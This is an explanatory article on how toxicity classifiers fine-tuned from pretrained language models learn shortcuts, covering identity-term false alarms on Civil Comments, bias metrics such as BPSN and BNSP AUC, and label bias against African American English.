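# Shortcuts and social bias in toxicity classifiers built from pretrained language models

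## How a pretrained language model becomes a toxicity classifier and why it learns shortcuts

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely readers are to find a piece of text toxic. Websites use these scores to pick out comments for moderators, and developers of language models use them to steer their models away from abusive writing. The definition of toxic varies between datasets. Discourse, a forum platform with a plugin for Google's widely used Perspective API, says the API's standard model targets rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. The API also scores narrower attributes, including insult, threat and identity attack, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hate speech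 and abuse classifiers work the same way but have narrower labels.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) shows that Perspective API flags "I identify as a black gay woman" as toxic but not "I identify as a straight white man", though neither sentence is rude. Words such as "gay" often appear in abusive comments, so a model trained on such comments can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

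### From unlabelled text to a score

Developers often build a toxicity classifier from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned much about a language from ordinary text. BERT is the standard example. The paper that introduced it, *BERT* (2018), divides training into pretraining on unlabelled text and fine-tuning on labelled examples of one task.

During pretraining, the training program hides some of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, 15% of them according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. BERT also trains on next sentence prediction, in which it predicts whether one sentence follows another. To predict a hidden token well, the model needs a list of numbers (a vector) for every token that reflects how it is used in that context. These vectors come to reflect regularities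 in the text, which can include regularities in how people write about social groups.

The developer then adds a classification layer. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the final vector of that marker, h, stands for the text as a whole. In the simplest case, with one toxicity score as output, the new layer multiplies h by a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

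score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The quantity z is the log-odds of toxicity, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and adding 1 to z multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Fine-tuning requires comments that people have labelled, such as those in Civil Comments, a large public collection from news sites. For a comment with label y (1 for toxic, 0 for not toxic) and score p, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

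loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A toxic comment with a score of 0.9 contributes a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. The training program averages the loss over a batch of comments and adjusts every weight slightly to lower that average. In BERT, this includes all the pretrained weights as well as the new layer. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or simply standard training. It minimises the average loss over all training examples, regardless of which groups they mention or who wrote them.

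To use the scores, a site chooses a threshold, such as 0.7, and flags every comment that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. The Discourse plugin sets its default thresholds fairly high and lets administrators change them.

### When a correlation is spurious

Suppose A is some feature of a comment, such as the presence of a given word, and Y is its label. The feature carries information about the label when

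P(Y = toxic | A = present) ≠ P(Y = toxic)

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation by an inequality of this form. The definition works well as a first filter because anyone can check it by counting. But it is so broad that it also covers the word "idiot", which few people would want a toxicity classifier to ignore.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend a broad definition of shortcuts that includes any correlation between a single word and the label. They argue that no single word should carry information about the label in a language understanding task, because any word can be negated or used metaphorically or sarcastically. A model that predicts a positive film review from "amazing" has learned how often reviewers use the word, but that doesn't mean it has understood the review. They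 acknowledge that the correlation is still useful to someone who only wants accurate predictions.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that this definition covers two different kinds of correlation. In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with a positive label. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because changing that word does not change the label. For Eisenstein, the inequality above is therefore necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient. Identifying one also requires knowledge of the task, which counting words in the dataset cannot provide. This view is more useful for moderation, because the complaint about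 the "black gay woman" sentence is that its score depends on words that do not make it rude.

Identity terms (words that name a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "woman") do not fit neatly in the same category as "pizza", because they sometimes affect whether a comment is toxic. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. The identity term in "my neighbour is Muslim" has no bearing on toxicity, but replacing "Muslims" with "toddlers" in "Muslims should not be allowed to vote" removes the attack. The term is necessary to that comment's toxicity but far from sufficient for it. Joshi and colleagues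 found, on a different task, that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal vectors significantly hurts performance. A toxicity classifier that ignored group names would probably also perform worse, missing attacks like this one, so the fault to look for is a score that rises merely because a group is mentioned.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not what makes a text toxic. If the link comes from how people collected or labelled the data, it is a dataset artefact. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it to make predictions.

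### A worked example

In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 comments, 800 are toxic. Three hundred of the comments name a certain group, and 90 of those are toxic.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total | Odds of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the group | 90 | 210 | 300 | 0.43 |
| Does not name it | 710 | 8,990 | 9,700 | 0.079 |
| All comments | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 | 0.087 |

The probability of toxicity is 0.08 overall and 0.30 for comments that name the group, so the inequality holds even though 70% of the comments that name the group are not toxic.

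A classifier with only this feature has log-odds z = b + wx, where x is 1 if the comment names the group and 0 otherwise. The values that fit the table best are b = ln 0.079 = −2.54 and w = ln(0.43 / 0.079) = ln 5.4 = 1.69.

Standard training finds this weight by itself. If w starts at zero and every comment scores 0.08, the scores of the 300 comments that name the group add up to 24, but 90 of those comments are toxic. The slope of the average loss with respect to w is the difference between these two numbers divided by the size of the dataset, (24 − 90) / 10,000 = −0.0066. Because the slope is negative, raising w lowers the loss. Training raises w until the 300 scores add up to 90, or 0.30 each.

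By then the average loss has dropped slightly, from 0.279 to 0.272. Each of the 90 toxic comments that name the group now contributes 1.20 instead of 2.53, while each of the 210 harmless ones contributes 0.36 instead of 0.08. The total loss falls by about 119 on the toxic comments and rises by about 57 on the harmless ones, so the average falls. The loss function doesn't distinguish this kind of gain from one that comes from recognising insults.

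A fine-tuned BERT uses the whole comment, so it could rely on the identity term quite differently. If it recognised hostility perfectly, the term would add no information and its best weight would be zero. The term is useful only in comments where hostility is hard to recognise. There is also some reason to expect networks to rely on easy cues, such as the presence of a single word. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions.

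### Where the idea comes from

Much of the early evidence for shortcuts in language models comes from natural language inference. A system for this task receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each type.

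In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, but the classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On the two MultiNLI test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common answer. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them. They often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, and a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a cause. Some of the clues may come from the workers' instructions. The example in the SNLI guidelines turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both of those words became signs of entailment. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference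 Datasets* (2019) recounts a similar result that Poliak and colleagues reported in 2018, with hypothesis-only models beating the most common answer on six of ten datasets.

The 67% is a fact about the data. To study the models people were using, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples the hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This is consistent with the model relying on the clues, though the second group could also be harder for other reasons.

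*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support that rule and 261 contradict it. The paper's test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The rule and two stricter versions of it give the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. For example, "the doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "the doctor paid the actor". BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary test set. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% for the three versions, while guessing would give 50%.

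McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's poor performance on HANS mostly to its training examples, which did too little to make the model use the grammar it had learned. Ignorance of grammar is an unlikely explanation, since other work had found that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the added examples used the same templates as the test. When the team left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled a number of them but failed completely on others.

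HANS probably exaggerates how much the models depended on word overlap. Joshi and colleagues compared it with ordinary MultiNLI examples in which the sentences also share most of their words but the answer is not entailment. RoBERTa-large, a later model in the BERT family, scored 56.2% on the HANS cases and 93.6% on the ordinary ones. HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so a low score can reflect unfamiliar constructions as well as the shortcut. The same caution applies to any set of artificial test sentences, including those for hate speech.

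Geirhos and colleagues grouped such results, along with many from computer vision, under the name shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their simplest demonstration uses small images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A three-layer network trained on these images easily classifies new ones of the same kind, but its accuracy falls to random guessing once the shapes can appear in the other positions. The network had learned to use location where people would have used shape, and nothing in the training images indicated which was intended.

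If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the labelled comments as a test set, it will contain the same correlations as the training data. In the worked example, roughly 30% of the held-out comments that name the group will also be toxic, so the shortcut will improve the test result.

### Sources of a shortcut, and evidence for one

Zhou and colleagues warn against applying lessons from natural language inference directly to toxicity detection. Inference examples usually have one correct answer, and their misleading patterns come mostly from how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Toxicity is more subjective, and its misleading patterns come from society, where people do attack groups by name and many regard some dialects as less proper than others.

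A toxicity classifier may learn a shortcut because of how its training texts were chosen. Gardner and colleagues modelled this with a collector who draws from an unbiased source, in which examples containing a given word are split evenly between two labels, but discards a fraction r of the examples that have the word and one of the labels. The other label's share of the remaining examples with the word is then 1 / (2 − r), which is 0.5 when r is 0 and 0.67 when r is 0.5. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way does not reduce the bias. Such selection could explain the table above. If only 8% of the comments naming the group on the site were toxic, but the collection method missed four in five of the harmless ones, about 30% of the collected comments naming the group would be toxic.

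Labelling is another possible source. Annotators who see a comment without its context may mistake a friendly greeting in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult, and the model then learns their error. Pretraining is a third, since the model may learn associations between groups and hostility before it is trained on any labelled comments. These sources can act together, and they need different remedies. For example, new labels will not help if the problem is which comments the dataset contains.

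A model trained on a dataset with a spurious correlation may not use that correlation. In MultiNLI, for example, the word "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86, but Ravuru and Srivastava note that this alone does not show whether BERT relies on the word. When they tested reliance by editing such features out of the text, they found that BERT used cues for contradiction that RoBERTa, trained on the same examples, did not.

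Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on different thirds of a set of tweets labeled for toxicity. In a third made up of easy examples, inoffensive mentions of minority groups correlated with the toxic label at 0.077, compared with 0.035 in a random third. Yet the model trained on the easy third wrongly flagged 5.9% of the harmless test tweets with such mentions, while the model trained on the random third flagged 9.3%. The easy third also produced a somewhat worse classifier overall, so training on easy examples doesn't solve the fairness problem. But the result shows that the strength of a correlation in the training data is a poor guide to what a model will do.

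Evidence about the model has to come from its behaviour. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the group named in a harmless sentence, and checks whether the prediction changes. A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that should reverse the label and checks whether the prediction reverses. A classifier that ignored identity terms would pass the invariance test but could still fail the sensitivity test on a comment like the one about voting.

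Whether a classifier's bias harms people also depends on how a site uses its scores. Suppose a classifier adds 1.69 to the log-odds of every comment that names the group, and a site flags comments at a threshold of 0.7. A comment that would otherwise score 0.07 scores 0.30 and is not flagged, but a blunt, harmless comment that would otherwise score 0.50 scores 0.84 and is flagged. The effect on the comment's author then depends on whether a moderator looks at the comment before it disappears and how often moderators overrule the score, neither of which anyone can learn by testing the classifier.

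## False alarms on Civil Comments that name a social group

Jigsaw, the Alphabet unit behind Perspective API, found that its own early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, though the sentence insults nobody. In *Conversation—AI*, Vasserman's slides on Jigsaw's work, a classifier without any bias correction scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" at 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46. *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, a post by the moderation software company Unitary, reports that users of Perspective API found in 2017 that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% and "I am a woman who is deaf" 77%.

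### The Wikipedia experiment

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced such scores to the training data, 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test sample 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives

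P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

so more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. "Queer" and "homosexual" were four to five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "atheist" was slightly less common.

The classifiers in this work were convolutional neural networks, which pick up patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. They were not transformers such as BERT, so the problem is older than the fine-tuning of pretrained transformers.

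To correct the imbalance, the team added harmless text containing the affected terms until the share of toxic examples for each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the networks were sensitive to length. The added text consisted of 4,620 extracts from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be harmless. They had 1,000 extracts labelled as a check, and 99.5% were harmless. For a control model, they added 4,620 random extracts to the training data instead. They trained every version ten times.

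For the test they wrote sentence templates, such as "I am ..." (harmless) and "I hate all ..." (toxic), and filled them with about 50 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the false positive rate for each term t, meaning the share of harmless sentences with that term that the classifier flags, with the rate for all terms together:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over all terms

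A lower sum means false alarms depend less on which group a sentence names. The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Added training text | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on templates | False positive equality difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| Random extracts | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| Harmless extracts with identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

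Fifty terms can add at most 50 to such a sum, so these figures presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the correction and 11 after it. The random extracts brought no improvement, so the extra data alone cannot explain the drop. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the imbalance in the data caused part of the bias, although most of the bias remained after the correction.

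### Comments with labels for the groups they name

Template sentences expose large faults, but few real comments look like them. Jigsaw's next test set came from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the service shut down, its owners left the public comments in an open archive, according to TensorFlow's dataset library, which includes them. The training portion has about 1.8 million comments.

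Jigsaw had crowd workers rate each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. The toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who found the comment toxic, so a comment that four out of ten called toxic has a label of 0.4. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label usually count 0.5 or more as toxic, which makes the comment with four votes non-toxic, the same as one with none. The annotators rated each comment without seeing the one it replied to.

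For about 450,000 of the comments, annotators also answered questions such as which genders or religions the comment referred to, choosing from a list. This catches mentions that a word search would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god". Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, reported how often the comments about some groups were toxic:

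| Group named | Comments | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.00% |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.68% |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.03% |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.29% |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.77% |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.38% |

These figures describe the data, not how a classifier treats the roughly 7,900 harmless comments in the last row.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

An ordinary AUC for all comments can look excellent while one group suffers most of the false alarms, because comments about that group are a small part of the total. Dixon and colleagues had proposed a version that mixes a group's comments with a sample of all comments. Jigsaw withdrew much of its support for that measure in Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, because it can hide bias when the groups differ in their share of toxic comments. The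 replacements are three AUCs that keep the group's comments apart from the "background", the comments that do not name the group:

- Subgroup AUC is the chance that a toxic comment naming the group outscores a harmless comment naming the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a toxic background comment outscores a harmless comment naming the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a toxic comment naming the group outscores a harmless background comment.

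Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 to three harmless comments that name the group, and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to three toxic comments that name no group. Matching each harmless comment with each toxic one makes nine pairs. The toxic comments at 0.8 and 0.9 outscore all three harmless ones, so six pairs are in the right order. The toxic comment at 0.5 outscores only the harmless one at 0.2, which adds a seventh. The BPSN AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78.

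Adding three toxic comments that name the group, with scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and three harmless background comments, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, gives a subgroup AUC and a BNSP AUC of 1.0. The classifier ranks every toxic comment naming the group above the harmless comments that name it and above the harmless background comments. Its one fault is that it scores comments naming the group too high. A high BNSP AUC with a low BPSN AUC is to be expected when a classifier treats the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. A low subgroup AUC instead points to a classifier that is poor at separating toxic from harmless comments about the group.

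Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and to the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless text. On template sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic sentences with the word from harmless ones almost perfectly, but more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. In the sixth version, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

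Results were less favourable on real comments. Bias fell for most groups in comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text, but changed much less when the team included longer comments. Bias did not improve for the Black and Asian groups even in short comments; Jigsaw had added no harmless text for these groups. In both versions, harmless comments about Black, gay and Jewish people were among those most likely to score too high, while comments about men, Christians and Asian people had the fewest false alarms.

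### Errors at the threshold a site uses

All of these AUCs depend only on the order of the scores. If harmless comments naming a group score 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, other harmless comments score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and every toxic comment scores above 0.80, then all three AUCs equal 1.0. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag every harmless comment naming the group and no other harmless comment. With a threshold of 0.75, it would make no mistakes. Perfect AUCs mean that some threshold works for everyone, but the site may be using a different one.

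Borkan and colleagues therefore added a measure of the shift itself, the average equality gap. For harmless comments it is

½ − P(a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment naming the group)

and it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning no shift. In the example above it takes its maximum of 0.5. For template sentences with "gay", it was 0.48 in Perspective's first version and 0.47 in the sixth, although the BPSN AUC had improved so much. Even after the correction, a harmless sentence with "gay" outscored a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time. The scores had come down far enough to fall below most toxic sentences, but not far enough to mix with those of other harmless ones.

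Who is worse off depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues consider a model that gives high scores to all comments containing "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people who use the word have their comments removed. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments wait longer.

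### The 2019 competition and fine-tuned transformers

In 2019 Jigsaw turned the problem into a public competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, with Civil Comments as the data. More than 3,000 teams took part. A quarter of a team's score came from its overall AUC, and a quarter came from each of the three group measures, averaged over nine groups by the formula

M = ((1/9) Σ a_g^(−5))^(−1/5)

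where a_g is the AUC for group g. The negative power gives the worst groups more weight. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 but M is 0.83, so a team could not easily make up for failing one group by doing well on the others. Only groups with more than 500 comments in the test set counted, however. Errors on comments about transgender or Latino people had no separate effect on the result.

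Vasserman reports that the winners used BERT models and gave different weight in training to comments that name groups. The best score, 0.947, came from a combination of several models. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, an openly available model trained on the competition data, reached 0.936 with a single RoBERTa, and Unitary later got 0.934 from a smaller model. The company borrowed its method from the second-placed team. The model learns to predict which groups a comment names as well as whether it is toxic, and training penalizes toxicity errors more heavily when the comment has identity labels.

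It is hard to judge false alarms from a score of 0.936, because the score combines four measures. An overall AUC of 0.97, a BNSP average of 0.97, a subgroup average of 0.92 and a BPSN average of 0.88 would produce almost the same number. The separate measures show that standard fine-tuning of a transformer does not remove the pattern. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on Civil Comments. Its BPSN AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 across eight groups, while its BNSP AUCs were about 0.95 or more where there were enough comments to measure them.

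The competition's measure doesn't cover every shortcut either. Unitary found that its "unbiased" model gave "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a score of 99.7%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". The sentence names no social group, so a developer could reduce the bias against all nine groups without noticing this error.

Results from a single training run also need some caution. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared more than a dozen pretrained language models on two toxicity tasks. Fairness could vary even more than accuracy when they changed the amount of training data or the random starting values, and model size explained little of the difference. The most accurate of several models may therefore be much less fair than another that is nearly as accurate.

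*Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection* (Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study from the games company Ubisoft, provides evidence at a fixed threshold. It tested classifiers on 16,008 lines of artificial game chat built from templates and identity terms. By labels based on human judgement, 51% of the lines were toxic. ToxBuster, a BERT model that Ubisoft had fine-tuned on real game chat, flagged 88%, while Perspective API, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged 14%. For a large cluster of terms that included "muslim", "black" and "trans", ToxBuster caught 91% to 100% of the toxic lines, but only 48% to 61% of the lines it flagged were toxic. The labels are rough, since four employees rated 1,363 lines and a simpler model extended their ratings to the rest. But errors in the labels are unlikely to account for the gap of 37 percentage points between ToxBuster's rate and the labelled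 rate. Perspective's rate was just as far below the labelled rate, which shows that a classifier can also flag far too few lines.

### When comments about a group are toxic more often

In Civil Comments, 28% of comments about gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. One could therefore reasonably argue that a classifier that gives comments about gay people higher scores is simply accurate.

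For prediction, this is partly right. Suppose some ambiguous wording is three times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, whichever group they name. For comments in general, the odds of toxicity start at 0.08/0.92 = 0.087 and rise to 0.26, a probability of 0.21. For comments about gay people, they start at 0.40 and rise to 1.19, a probability of 0.54. Both are the best available forecasts for this dataset, yet a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the second comment. The forecast is a fair reason for a moderator to look at that comment first, but a poor reason to delete it automatically, because 46 out of every 100 such comments are harmless and would be deleted because of what other people write about gay people.

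None of this justifies a high score for a film festival announcement whose wording is clearly harmless. A large number of toxic comments about a group does not by itself lower the BPSN AUC, because the only comments about that group it uses are harmless ones. The Wikipedia experiment also suggests that classifiers gain little accuracy from associating group names with toxicity. When Dixon and colleagues weakened that association, the AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.960 to 0.959.

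The difference in rates counts against one simple idea of fairness, that a site should flag the same share of comments about every group. If comments about gay people are toxic three times as often, a site could meet that standard only by letting through more attacks on them or flagging more harmless comments about everyone else. Borkan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring whether the classifier performs equally well for each group.

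How often comments about a group are toxic also depends on where people write them. Adragna, Creager and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* that mentions of race may predict toxicity well on a white supremacist forum and much less well on a forum that welcomes diversity. To test what happens when the association changes, they used sets of Civil Comments in which half the comments were toxic and half were about a given group. In the training sets, 80% or 90% of the toxic comments were about the group, and in the test set only 10% were. They trained a simple classifier in the standard way on a pretrained language model's sentence vectors. When the group was Black people, its accuracy was 85.3% on new comments like the training data and 48.2% on the reversed test set, slightly worse than guessing. For comments about Muslims, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 48.6%.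 Real forums rarely differ as sharply as these artificial sets, so the drop is an extreme case. But a developer who trains a classifier on news comments and sells it to a forum for gay teenagers is relying on an association that may not hold there.

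## African American English and biased labels

A classifier can wrongly flag a comment as toxic even when the comment names no group. African American English (AAE) is a dialect with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Many, but not all, Black Americans speak it, as do some people who are not Black. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while an AAE greeting with a reclaimed spelling of the n-word scored 90%.

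Annotators usually see only the text of a tweet, not who wrote it or whether the writer was talking to a friend. The same word can be a greeting between two Black friends and a slur from a stranger, and an annotator who can't tell which may well choose "offensive". If many annotators do this, harmless features that often appear alongside such words, such as the spelling "dey" for "they", also come to predict the toxic label. Standard training then raises the weight of these features, as it did for the group name in the worked example with 10,000 comments, but here, unlike in that example, some of the labels are wrong.

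### Inferring dialect from a tweet

Tweets carry no dialect label, so most of this research relies on a detector that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built from 59.2 million tweets with US locations. For each tweet they looked up the census block group, a neighbourhood of typically 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents over all of a user's tweets. A statistical model sorted the words into four vocabularies, one for each population group. It assigns a word to vocabulary k with a probability proportional to

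(how common the word is in vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10π_k) / (n + 10)

where n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them currently belong to vocabulary k, and π_k is group k's share of the user's neighbourhoods. The program repeats this for every word until the assignments settle. An average tweet had about nine words, so the neighbourhood and the rest of the tweet have roughly equal influence. A person in a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore write a tweet that the model assigns to the white-aligned vocabulary. The share of a tweet's words in the Black-aligned vocabulary serves as the probability that the tweet is in AAE.

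Blodgett and colleagues tested whether the detector recovered known features of AAE, but nobody checked its probabilities against dialect labels from people. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sumn" for "something", 30 were more typical of the Black-aligned vocabulary. Three grammatical constructions, including the habitual "be" in "I be tripping", were roughly 9 to 14 times as common among users of Black-aligned language as among users of white-aligned language.

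However, the constructions were most frequent in tweets with an AAE probability between 0.7 and 0.8 and rarer above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter. Researchers who keep only tweets above 0.8 get plenty of AAE vocabulary but less of its grammar. The detector is also a poor predictor of an individual's race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between its AAE probability and whether the tweet's author reported being Black.

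### From labels to false alarms

Sap and colleagues applied the detector to two widely used datasets. One, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. They trained a classifier on each dataset and measured its false positives on held-out tweets. Then they ran both classifiers on two collections of tweets without toxicity labels. They inferred the dialect of each tweet in one collection, and users had reported their own race in the other.

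| | Trained on 2017 data, "offensive" | Trained on 2018 data, "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of label with AAE probability | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| False positive rate, AAE | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| False positive rate, white-aligned | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Average predicted probability, AAE tweets | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| Average predicted probability, white-aligned tweets | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Average predicted probability, Black authors | 20.0% | 10.8% |
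| Average predicted probability, white authors | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The first row describes the data and the others describe the classifiers. The gap between Black and white authors is smaller than the gap between dialects, perhaps because Black authors write many of their tweets in general American English. The classifiers also made the opposite mistake more often on white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the 2018 data judged as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets with those labels.

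These classifiers were recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word, and not fine-tuned transformers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used an even simpler method, logistic regression on words and short phrases. They trained one classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and compared predictions for 1.1 million tweets by users of Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by users of white-aligned language. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier assigned an undesirable label to Black-aligned tweets significantly more often:

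| Training data and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 data, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 2017 data, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2018 data, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| 2018 data, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Activists' labels, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Another dataset, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Both exceptions were for the racism label, which the classifiers almost never used. The gap for sexism appeared even though feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled those tweets.

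Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps using a different method and more datasets, which makes their work a useful check on the classifiers. However, both teams used the 2017 and 2018 datasets and measured dialect with Blodgett and colleagues' detector, so an error in the detector would affect all of these results.

Zhou and colleagues, citing Sap and colleagues, write that this bias suppresses speech by Black authors. The cited evidence consists of predictions on archived tweets, and neither team observed a platform removing tweets. Such predictions make harm likely where a site deletes posts based on their scores. The same errors can also affect other models, since detoxified language models can become worse at handling AAE and reward models can give it lower scores.

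### Why a held-out test misses the bias

On held-out tweets from the 2017 dataset, Sap and colleagues' classifier had an accuracy of 94.3% for AAE and 87.5% for white-aligned English. Most tweets in this dataset are labeled offensive, so wrongly flagging the few others lowers accuracy only slightly. If 93% of the AAE tweets had that label, wrongly flagging 46.3% of the rest would lower accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points. A developer who compared only the two accuracies would conclude that the classifier worked better for AAE and miss the false alarms.

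The false positive rates reveal a problem, but they cover only tweets that annotators labelled inoffensive. If annotators label a friendly greeting offensive and the classifier flags it, the test counts the prediction as correct.

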